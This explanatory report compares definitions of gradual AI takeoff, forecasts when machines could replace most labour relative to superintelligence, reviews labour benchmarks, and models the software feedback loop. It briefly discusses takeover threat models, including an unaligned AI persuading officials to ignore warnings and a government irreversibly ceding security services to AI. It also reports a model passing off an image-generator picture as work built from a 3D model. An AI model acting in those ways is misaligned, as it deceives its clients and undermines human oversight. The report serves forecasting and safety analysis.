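# Gradual AI takeoff: what follows if most human labour can be automated more than a year before superintelligence

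## What is a gradual takeoff, and what exactly is the window?

An AI takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence. Writers define its start and end differently. Most call the starting point artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly avoids the term, because different people mean different things by it, and uses a sequence of narrower milestones instead. The endpoint is artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

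Somewhere along the way, machines may become able to do nearly all the work that people do for a living. If this happens well before the first ASI, there will be a period in which most workers are replaceable and no superintelligence exists yet. That period is the window. It matters because people who own capital or hold office might do well in it while everyone else loses their bargaining power. The window opens at the 90% point, the date from which AI and robots could replace at least 90% of human labour, and it closes when the first ASI exists:

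window = date of the first ASI − date of the 90% point

In this report, a takeoff is gradual if the window is longer than one year and sudden if it is a year or less. If the 90% point came in March 2031 and ASI in September 2033, the window would be two and a half years and the takeoff gradual. If ASI instead arrived in December 2031, the window would be nine months and the takeoff sudden. The window is negative if ASI comes first, as it would if a company built a superintelligence before machines could do the work of plumbers and nurses.

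The window opens when most human labour is replaceable, meaning that machines could do it at acceptable cost, even if people still do it. Unemployment might therefore look ordinary on the window's first day.

### Ninety per cent of what?

The share of labour that machines can replace depends on the unit used to measure it. In an invented economy of 100 people who all work the same hours, suppose machines can do everything that 60 of them do. For the other 40, machines can handle four fifths of the hours but not the last fifth, such as the part where a surgeon has to answer for the result. Measured in hours, machines can replace 60 + 32 = 92% of the labour, so the 90% point has passed. Measured in whole jobs, they can replace 60%. If the 40 earn three times as much as the 60, and their pay is spread evenly over their hours, machines can replace 156 of every 180 units of wages, or 87%, so the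 90% point is still ahead. A count of tasks could give almost any percentage, because it depends on how finely someone divides the work.

Hours are probably the best default measure, since they add up across occupations. But they don't show whether the last unautomated fifth of a job is enough to keep a worker in it, which is what the worker would most like to know.

The set of jobs that the percentage is measured against can also change. Two centuries ago most people worked on the land, and machines have since taken over most of that work, but this doesn't count as passing a 90% point because people moved into other jobs. A sensible count therefore has to include the work that people could move into. The AI Futures Project imagines each future system placed in the present-day economy, which fixes the list of jobs but leaves out those that don't exist yet.

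Physical work makes a larger difference, because the 90% point includes it while ASI is defined by cognitive tasks alone. If robots lag a few years behind software, the window could vanish. People who count only cognitive work will put the start of the window earlier and find it longer, even if they agree with others about the technology.

The word "replaceable" is also ambiguous. Labour could count as replaceable once AI is capable of doing the work (a capability reading), or only once there are enough chips and robots to do it (a capacity reading). The two readings differ if a system could do any office job but the world had too few chips to run the copies. The AI Futures Project's milestone for expert-level AI falls between them. It requires a system that can do 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at the same time. The system qualifies if it could do any tenth of them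 with half of the country's AI computing power. If the computing needs scale in proportion, all the AI chips in the country might then cover no more than about a fifth of remote jobs at once. The condition of acceptable cost accounts for some of this scarcity, since scarce machines are expensive, but not all of it, because machines could be cheap for the first million jobs and unobtainable for the next billion.

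Wording like this can move forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for unaided machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. (Language models drafted most of their report, with people directing and checking.) That explanation fits badly with the AI Futures Project's account of the question, which was about all occupations becoming "fully automatable" rather than actually being automated. If machines outperform people at every task, little should stop any occupation from being automatable. A good part of the 69-year gap therefore probably comes from respondents picturing tasks in one case and whole jobs in the other.

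### Clock time and milestones

The best-known older definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who classified takeoffs by how long they last in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He measures from a system at roughly human level to strong superintelligence, which Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes as intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". That is a higher bar than ASI. Bostrom's period will also usually start before the 90% point, because one human-level system can exist long before machines can do 90% of all labour. A takeoff with a window of two or three years is therefore most likely "moderate" in his terms, and "slow" only if the periods before and after the window are very long.

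*Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring takeoff speed by how much useful work humanity can do on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, between human-level AI and superintelligence, rather than by calendar time. If automation made every computer scientist 100 times as effective, they could do more than a year of today's work in four days, and a takeoff of a few days might still be under control. This measure seems right for technical research. Calendar time is a better measure for jobs and political power, because making programmers 100 times as effective would not speed up elections and court cases by the same amount.

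Tobias Baumann's definition of a soft takeoff, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* also covers, is the closest to the window. He looks at how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of world economic activity rises, with time adjusted for either economic growth or the rate of social change. Unlike the 90% point, which depends on what AI could do, his measure counts what AI actually does.

The AI Futures Project replaces the vague term "human level" with milestones, each with a test of what the system could do if it were placed in the present day.

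| Milestone | What the system could do | Limit on computing power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated Coder (AC) | All of an AI company's coding, as productively as its human coders working without AI | 5% of the company's supply |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All of its AI research: coding as above, plus research taste equal to a staff made up entirely of copies of its best researcher | A further 1% for research taste |
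| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | 95% of US remote jobs, at the level of top experts, after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources | Any tenth of the jobs on half of US AI computing power |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | 95% of US remote jobs, as far above the best human as the "2x gap" requires | None stated beyond the large company's resources |

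"Research taste" means skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The 2x gap needs a little arithmetic. The group places a system on the scale of human ability by asking how many standard deviations above the median it stands, and requires

(system − best human) = 2 × (best human − median human).

If the best human is 3 standard deviations above the median, the system must be 9 above it. In a normal distribution, about one person in ten billion billion would reach that level. The group makes sense of this figure by imagining people drawn from parallel Earths. Nobody could verify that a system had reached this level by comparing it with actual people, so deciding when the window closes will always be partly a judgement.

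None of the four milestones is the 90% point. TED-AI comes closest, but it covers only remote jobs, which exclude physical work, and the group calls its translation from research skills to general abilities very rough. A forecast of the time from AC to ASI therefore doesn't give the length of the window without a further guess about progress in robotics. In one comparison by the AI Futures Project, changing a single parameter moves that forecast from 1 year to 1.75 years.

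### Christiano's doubling test

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defines takeoff speed by economic growth, which avoids the question of what counts as human level. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast if no such period comes first. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with 100% for doubling in one year. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* adds "no takeoff" for the case in which output never doubles within a year.

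Christiano chose economic output as his measure because he thinks the disagreement over takeoff is about the years before powerful AGI. He expects weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, whereas his opponents expect a world much like today's until shortly before powerful AGI arrives. Measuring output would show which view is right. He also thinks output is a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantage.

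A fast takeoff in this sense may have two precedents. Kokotajlo, a forecaster then writing for the research group AI Impacts and now at the AI Futures Project, went through estimates of gross world product since prehistory. For each date he checked how long the economy had taken to double, and whether it had ever before doubled in four times as many years or fewer. He found two apparent cases where it had not. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or fewer. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently with no earlier doubling in 24,000 years or fewer. The records for this second case are so sparse that he had to extrapolate from the pace of growth just before it, at which a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years. The three centuries after 1300 come close to being a third case, but they followed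 two centuries of decline, and an earlier doubling had been fast enough to rule them out.

The industrial revolution was therefore a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. It is unclear how much reassurance this offers, because economic history contains few doublings and the early figures are reconstructions. The less certain of the two exceptions also coincides with the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, one of the few events that look at all like the arrival of a new kind of economy.

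### Why "continuous" does not mean "slow"

Christiano's term has caused a good deal of confusion, because many people who expect a "slow" takeoff expect a continuous one, which is different. Barnett calls a takeoff continuous when AI develops roughly as one would have expected by extrapolating past progress. This definition concerns how surprising the progress is, and it sets no minimum length for the takeoff, since a continuous curve can be very steep.

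Raemon, who writes on the forum LessWrong, objects to the term "slow takeoff" in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Raemon long took it to mean a takeoff that lasts longer by the calendar, but now weakly expects such a takeoff to be shorter. Raemon proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead. In a smooth takeoff, people use each generation of AI to help build the next, so progress speeds up early, whereas in a sharp one they apply AI seriously to AI development only near the end.

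Smooth progress can still fail Christiano's test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* splits the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts tiny but grows much faster, it barely affects total output until it is about to become the larger part.

Christiano's reply was an example in which AI output triples every year, and the general case follows easily from it. Suppose that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that world output is human output plus AI output. Set human output to 1, let AI output be a, and let a multiply by g each year. World output then doubles within a year once

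1 + ga = 2(1 + a), that is, once a = 1/(g − 2).

For g = 3 this gives a = 1. AI output starts the year equal to human output and ends it at three times human output, so the total doubles from 2 to 4. Four years earlier AI output was only 1/81, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years, just short of doubling. If human output also grows 3% a year, the total grows by a factor of 2.2 over the four years, so the four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling and the takeoff is slow.

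Now let g = 4. The one-year doubling begins when AI output is only half of human output. Over the four years before it, total output has grown by a factor of only about 1.7, including ordinary growth, so this takeoff is fast, even though output grew without a sudden jump in both cases.

Christiano originally put the chance of a fast takeoff by his test at 30%. In that discussion he raised it to 40–50%, and placed almost all of it on scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow. He thinks that people and AI working together will produce more than the sum of what each makes alone, which brings growth forward and makes a slow takeoff more likely. AI systems that mostly do AI research make a fast one more likely. Because so much of the probability is near the boundary, classifying a takeoff as "fast" is less informative than the word suggests.

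### The objection to measuring takeoff by GDP

Kokotajlo raises a deeper objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that what people should care about is the point of no return, the day or more likely the period in which humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk from AI. Some AI abilities lead to faster growth and others to a point of no return, each after a delay. There is no reason for the two sets of abilities to arrive together or for the delays to match, so the point of no return may come years before any jump in growth.

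He gives several ways this could happen. To speed up the whole world economy, AI must be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a single very clever system that costs a million dollars a day could give a political faction its power. A coup doesn't require factories, as new products do. Rival superpowers might hoard their best systems, so little of the technology reaches the market. An unaligned AI might not need to seize anything at first if it could persuade those in charge to keep ignoring the people who warn about it.

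Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, though growth in world output accelerated only around 1850. Christiano replied, in the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, that growth in 1700 was already extraordinary by the standards of the time. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, while the world's grew by 0.09% and 0.18%. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, and that the example supports him less than he had thought. Christiano's figures do not affect the argument about two separate delays, because it does not depend on this example.

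Price indexes based on a fixed basket of goods can also hide large differences in what machines can do. Suppose half of what the world buys becomes ten times cheaper while the other half keeps its price. The basket now costs 55% of what it did. If the first half instead becomes ten thousand times cheaper, a further thousandfold drop, the basket still costs just over 50%.

Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions in the period leading up to the point of no return: whether there are smaller failures to learn from first, whether the important AI systems differ from one another, whether people are widely alarmed, whether progress is spread over many projects, and whether the world is already changing fast and strangely. These are good questions, but the answers are hard to measure. He more or less admits this, and prefers a definition that captures what matters even though it needs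 work to make precise.

Part of his objection does not apply to the window, because both its start and its end depend on what machines could do rather than on GDP. But in one of his scenarios, a government builds a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. At that price, hardly any labour can be replaced at acceptable cost, so the window has not opened, even though the system is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. A point of no return can therefore come before the window opens, so even a long window may come too late for anyone to use.

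### One timeline, several verdicts

An invented timeline shows how far the definitions can diverge.

- January 2030: an AI company's systems take over all its coding (AC). A year later they do all its research (SAR).
- July 2031: AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI). On the capability reading, 90% of cognitive work is now replaceable.
- October 2032: a government gives AI systems control of its security services and can no longer take it back. Several rival companies with quite different systems exist by then, and public accidents have caused wide alarm.
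- January 2033: AI and robots could do 90% of all labour, physical work included, at acceptable cost. There are enough machines to do it everywhere at once only from January 2035.
- July 2034: the first ASI exists. Strong superintelligence in Bostrom's sense follows in January 2036.

World output grows by 4% in 2031, 6% in 2032, 12% in 2033 and 30% in 2034. In 2035 it doubles within a year for the first time. Scores on tests of AI ability stay on their old trend throughout.

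| Definition | Measurement | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Window, all labour, capability reading | 18 months | Gradual |
| Window, cognitive work only | 3 years | Gradual |
| Window, all labour, capacity reading | −6 months | Sudden |
| Bostrom's clock time | 4.5 years | Moderate |
| Christiano's doubling test | Output grows by a factor of 1.6 in the four years before 2035 | Fast |
| AI Futures Project, AC to ASI | 4.5 years | No label, only a length |
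| Barnett's continuity | Progress on trend | Continuous |
| Kokotajlo's conditions | All met before October 2032 | Slow |

People could agree on every event in this story and still disagree about whether the takeoff was gradual. Christiano's test classifies it as fast, even though more than four years separate the first automated coders from superintelligence, because economic output responds late. The choice between the capability and capacity readings moves the start of the window by two years, which is enough to change the verdict from gradual to sudden. Dating errors add further uncertainty. If historians could date the 90% point and the first ASI only to within six months each, a window they estimated at 18 months might have lasted from 6 to 30. People living through it would know even less, because they could not tell how long the window was until it ended.

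## Would most human labour become replaceable before superintelligence exists?

Most desk work would become replaceable before superintelligence exists, almost by definition. When the first superintelligence arrives, machines will be able to do virtually all cognitive work, and they will have passed 90% at some earlier date. The exception is work that machines can do only at too high a price. For example, accountants aren't replaceable if a superintelligence is too expensive to use for tax returns.

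Physical work comes with no such guarantee, so the window for all labour could still be negative.

The order in which AI automates different kinds of work affects how long before superintelligence machines can do most desk work, and whether robots have time to become capable of most physical work too. If AI research is automated first and this speeds up AI progress, superintelligence might arrive while most other jobs still need people. A gap of more than a year between the two is much more likely if AI can do ordinary jobs before it can do AI research, or at about the same time.

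### Why AI research might go first

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include people from OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI research is easier to automate than most work. It happens mostly on computers, so automating it doesn't require robots. Success is often easy to measure, because an AI system can change a piece of training code, run it and see whether the result is better. Experiments in biology are slower and noisier. AI companies also have more data on their own work than on anyone else's, and a company that automated its research would gain a large advantage over its rivals.

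Recent evidence fits this view. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues report that the best AI systems can now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

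These reasons are convincing for writing code and running experiments. They are weaker for research taste, which a Superhuman AI Researcher would also need, because it may take months to learn whether a research direction was good. AI has made some progress here too, and in some situations it is better than experts at predicting which ideas will work. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI research could end up like the surgeon's job in the previous section, with machines able to do the work that fills most of the hours and people staying on for the rest.

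Even if AI research were fully automated first, most human labour could still become replaceable before superintelligence exists. A system that can run a research project for months has to plan, use software, write clearly and recover from its mistakes, and many office jobs require little else. Most desk work would probably become replaceable soon afterwards, unless the software feedback loop produced superintelligence first or AI companies kept nearly all their chips for research. Chan and colleagues also allow that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cyber security long before it is superhuman in general. In that case, AI research might be among the first jobs to be automated, and superintelligence might still be a long way off.

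### Why ordinary work might go first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers, as they argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025).

One argument that it would is that AI companies can earn far more by automating the rest of the workforce than by automating research, because spending on labour in general is about 20 times spending on research labour. Research also accounts for only an estimated fifth of growth in US labour productivity. Privately funded research and development added about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, and including public research raises the estimate to 0.4 points, compared with total labour productivity growth of 1.9% a year.

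This is good evidence about where most of the value lies, but weak evidence about which work AI will be able to do first. Erdil and Barnett point out that firms capture only part of the benefit of their research. But an AI company that builds the next model before its rivals captures much of that benefit, and can profit without selling automated research to anyone. It can also use the same model for its own research and its customers' paperwork.

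Erdil and Barnett's argument about skills bears more directly on which would come first. They judged that six of the 14 tasks an official US survey of occupations lists for medical scientists require only abstract reasoning, such as writing, coding or mathematics. Only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. The other four involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples, operating laboratory equipment and directing long studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all this, it will already have taken over many routine jobs.

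Medical science is a favourable example for their argument because it involves laboratory work, such as preparing tissue samples, that AI researchers don't do. Without that work, the argument is that research requires long projects, coordination with other people and skilled use of ordinary software. AI is much better at these things now than when they wrote. The argument still works well against the idea that AI will automate science as a whole before everything else. Against the narrower claim that AI research will be automated first, it mainly shows that other desk jobs may follow soon after.

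In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make a different case for early and broad automation, based on falling computing costs. They estimate that better chips and more efficient software cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work by a factor of at least four each year. At a factor of four, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Whatever AI can do now would become a commodity, and companies could automate a lot of office work even if the best systems stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues also think AI progress may keep accelerating, in which case breakthroughs across science and technology could change society several times, instead of once when AGI arrives.

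Falling prices don't guarantee that 90% of desk work becomes replaceable before ASI. Genewein and colleagues accept that many cognitive tasks may still need people, and that more advanced systems may use enough computing power to cancel out the savings. They also don't say whether AI research would be automated before or after other work. AI that improves AI is one of their four routes to superintelligence, and several of the routes could run in parallel. Their ASI is also further off than the one in this report, since it has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. That leaves more time for ordinary automation to come first.

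Prices can also delay the start of the window. The human-level system from the previous section costs $10,000 per hour of thought. If that cost fell fourfold every year, it would reach $39, which is in the range of ordinary wages, after four years. If ASI arrived after only three years, an hour would still cost $156, and most desk work would not yet be replaceable at acceptable cost unless a cheaper system had appeared by then. The window could then be negative even for cognitive work. The prices that AI companies charge for a given level of performance have recently fallen faster, by a factor of 13 a year in one average that Genewein and colleagues cite. At that rate, the drop to $39 would take a little over two years.

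All of this assumes that useful systems somewhat short of superintelligence will exist. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about that. Christiano held that weaker systems will transform the world first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued that small differences in design can make enormous differences in results. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but nowhere near 10% of the impact on their environment. Christiano's explanation is that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers constantly aim for it.

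Yudkowsky also expects regulation to keep weaker systems out of much of the economy. That could delay replacement, but drivers become replaceable once machines can drive as well and as cheaply, even if the law keeps the machines off the road. His point about design matters more to this question, because a system that suddenly became general could overtake people in most jobs at once and already be close to superintelligence. So far AI's ability to do paid work has risen in steps, as Christiano would expect, although the latest steps have been large.

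### How much paid work can AI do now?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a direct test of this. The test uses 240 real projects that freelancers on Upwork had completed for clients, such as product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the AI passes if a reasonable client would accept its version as at least as good.

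When the index came out in October 2025, the best system passed on 2.5% of projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a mid-2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, reports a top score of 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Even Fable 5 often falls short in ways a client would notice. It redesigned an engagement ring much better than earlier systems had, but the prongs holding the stone were still below professional standard.

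Some of the rise comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first systems had one hour per project and little relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second AI system that criticised their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of the default $50, because it costs more to run.

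AI's success rate on the projects rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in roughly eight months, or from one success for every 39 failures to one for every five or so. That is about a sevenfold increase in the odds. If they kept rising at that rate, the score would reach 90% in about another 16 months, near the end of 2027. This is a very rough calculation from two points, and the change in test conditions probably makes the projected rise too fast. Still, a score of 16% is compatible with reaching 90% much sooner than most people would guess from the score alone.

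In February 2026 the best AI system's work matched or beat a professional's on 74% of the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval, while the top score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. For GDPval, experts wrote 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations with a substantial amount of digital work, and other experts compare the AI's output with a professional's. Brand and Burnham compare both benchmarks with APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor.

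| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Origin | Real freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts to be hard for AI |
| Content | Mostly visual and audio work | Mostly research and writing | Banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Information supplied | Only what is needed | Only what is needed | Much more than is needed |
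| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Judge | Human experts | Human experts | AI, using a list of criteria |
| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

Brand and Burnham thought the Remote Labor Index was harder because its projects take people longer and because AI is weak at multimedia work. Later results count against the first explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that AI did no worse on projects that took people longer, and if anything slightly better. APEX-Agents also has the shortest tasks of the three benchmarks, yet AI scored much lower on it than on GDPval, though partly because its writers made the tasks difficult on purpose. The kind of work and the state of the files that come with it seem to matter more than how long the work takes.

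This finding also weakens one of the arguments about order. Forecasts that AI will soon complete months-long research projects assume that it will progress from short tasks to longer ones. That pattern has held in coding but not in the freelance projects, where current systems can finish some digital art in minutes but still can't transcribe music. A forecast for AI research therefore can't be assumed to apply to the rest of the workforce.

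The GDPval figure is also out of date. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, claims the lead in professional work and computer use, so the best score is probably higher by now. But high scores on tests like these would not mean that machines could do the jobs. The tasks come with clear instructions and most of the necessary information, and nobody has to talk to a client halfway through. The Remote Labor Index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out work that involves direct contact with clients. If such work made up more than a tenth of remote hours, an AI could get a perfect score and still be unable to replace 90% of the remote workforce. Brand and Burnham expect that people in these professions would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

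Checking AI work is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that gave about the right pass rate for the earlier models it was calibrated on. But it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, where human judges passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where they passed 8.33%. In one case, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of producing it from the 3D model, which was crude and unfinished. Noticing this required opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI is still bad at. Any estimate of replaceable labour that relies on AI to grade AI could be too high for the same reason.

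Whether surveys suggest that human labour will become replaceable before ASI also depends on whether they ask about tasks or occupations. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for when machines overtake human workers is 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. For someone who expects ASI in 2060, the first date is 13 years before ASI and the second is 56 years after it.

### Physical work

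None of these tests covers manual labour. The Remote Labor Index excludes it, and GDPval concentrates on occupations with a lot of digital work. Yet the 90% point depends on it heavily. Suppose AI can do every hour of cognitive work, and physical work makes up a share p of all hours. To reach 90% overall, robots must then be able to do a share of the physical hours equal to

1 − 0.1/p.

| Physical share of all hours | Share of physical hours that robots must be able to do |
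| --- | --- |
| 10% | None |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 50% | 80% |

Unless physical work is a very small part of the economy, robots must be able to do most of it before the window opens, including work in homes and on building sites. A robot that can do only repetitive warehouse work doesn't bring the 90% point much closer.

Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, thinks robots are far behind AI. In an interview with the non-profit Palisade Research, which IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* dates to 15 November 2026, he predicted "broadly superhuman AI" by about the end of 2027. NDTV's *All Humans Will Become Unemployable* notes that this is his personal forecast, not Anthropic's position. He expects nearly everyone to lose their current job, move briefly into another occupation, and later become permanently unemployable. He expects manual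 jobs to last longer because "there aren't enough robots yet", as quoted in Indulgexpress' *Will humans become permanently unemployable?* Companies would first have to develop better robots and then, according to The Free Press Journal, manufacture billions of them.

Lin's "broadly superhuman AI" at least matches the best human expert in almost every field. That is roughly the level of TED-AI and lower than ASI, so his sequence leaves open whether ASI or the 90% point comes first. The order depends on how long AI then takes to become much better than the best experts, and on how long robots take to catch up. If AI reached Lin's level at the end of 2027 and became an ASI two years later, the window for cognitive work would be at least two years. If robots could do three quarters of physical work only from the end of 2032, the window for all work would be minus three years, because ASI would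 come first.

There is some reason to think that robots would catch up sooner. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, describes powerful AI as having no body but being able to control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory to design robots for itself. If the main obstacle is poor control software in today's robots, expert-level AI might remove it well before ASI, and on the capability reading the 90% point could follow soon after. If the obstacle is hands that are too clumsy or wear out too quickly, human or AI engineers would have to build and test new ones, which takes time however clever the designer is. On the capacity reading, the world would also need the factories to make enough robots.

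If ASI arrives within a few years, it will probably come before machines can do most human labour, because Lin's billions of robots would otherwise have to appear almost immediately. If ASI is decades away, robots have time to improve, and it is much more likely that machines could do most desk and physical work first. In either case, machines could probably do most desk work before ASI exists, but the gap could be as short as a few months.

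## How long could the window last?

Once machines can do most desk work, the time left before superintelligence depends on how fast AI improves. At present human researchers improve it, with help from AI and a growing supply of chips. If AI takes over the research, progress could speed up so much that superintelligence follows within months. Progress could also slow as the easy improvements run out, and the window might then stay open for many years.

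### The software feedback loop

Suppose an AI company has a system that can do all of its research. The company runs as many copies as its chips allow to look for better software. When they find a way to do the same work with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which then look for the next improvement. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

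The workforce would be large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could produce about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. If a researcher's working day takes 500,000 tokens, that would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands the leading AI companies now employ. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, and that none of the capacity would go to customers.

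Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The returns to research effort, r, show which of the two effects is stronger. Doubling the total research done so far makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

To double efficiency, researchers have to raise cumulative effort by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the workforce is now twice as large, because efficiency has doubled and the number of chips is fixed. Each doubling therefore takes

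2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 the two effects cancel and progress continues at a steady pace. Above 1 each doubling is quicker than the last, which produces a software intelligence explosion. Below 1 each is slower. The same reasoning applies if improvements make the AI researchers cleverer instead of more numerous, provided that a doubling of efficiency is worth twice as many researchers. Nobody knows whether it is.

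As an illustration, suppose ASI requires software about a thousand times more efficient (ten doublings) than when AI research is first fully automated, and the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | Total if ASI is twenty doublings away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 19 months | 98 months | 55 years |
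| 1 | The same | 4 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 weeks | 25 months | 33 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 6 days | 14 months | 14 months |

A fairly small increase in r, from 0.8 to 1.2, cuts the passage to ASI from eight years to two. The distance to ASI matters a lot when r is low but hardly matters when r is 1.9, because the last doublings happen so quickly.

The length of the first doubling matters at every value of r. In this formula each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before, so ten doublings that start at four months need almost eight months even if r is very large. The total can be shorter only if the first doubling is faster, which is quite possible because four months is close to the current pace. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software now doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months, with people doing much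 of the research. Millions of automated researchers might manage the first doubling in one month, and the ten doublings would then take about six months at r = 1.2 and 25 months at r = 0.8.

The value of r also can't stay above 1 forever, because software will eventually reach physical and computational limits. If r falls below 1 before ASI, the loop dies out and there can be little further progress until there are more chips.

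### How good are the estimates of r?

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the main estimates of r. As Chan and colleagues report them, the central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. The 90% intervals are very wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values at which progress slows down. In the example above, the passage takes ten months at r = 3.21, 14 years at r = 0.73 and about 13,000 years at r = 0.38, which in effect means that the loop has failed.

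Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would speed up, using central values for how much a larger workforce speeds up research and how quickly ideas become harder to find. With these values averaged over the three subfields, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months, and a year's worth of today's progress would then take five weeks.

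Chan and colleagues' formula gives faster progress than the simple one for the same r. With ten doublings, the first taking four months, the passage takes about 16 months instead of 19 or 20. This is because their averages imply that doubling the workforce makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe, since extra researchers often duplicate each other's work, as Chan and colleagues point out. The simple formula assumes that doubling the workforce doubles the pace, which may still overstate the effect.

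The estimates of r may also be biased. They use data from years when companies were rapidly buying more chips, so some of the progress they credit to research may have depended on those chips. This would make the estimates too high for a loop that runs on a fixed supply of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill also measure research labour by counting the authors who publish in a field, so their result depends on where they draw the field's boundaries. An r somewhat above 1 looks a little more likely than one below it, but the evidence cannot rule out either.

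### The other brakes

Chan and colleagues discuss four brakes on the loop. One is diminishing returns, which r already includes. The other three could stop the loop even if r is well above 1.

A shortage of computing power and data could prolong the window. Researchers test ideas by training models, and 20 million automated researchers sharing today's chips would have very few chips each. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence available suggests that a software intelligence explosion is impossible. More efficient software doesn't solve this problem by itself, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for full-sized training runs in the same proportion. But it is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale, though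 they already extrapolate successfully from very small models.

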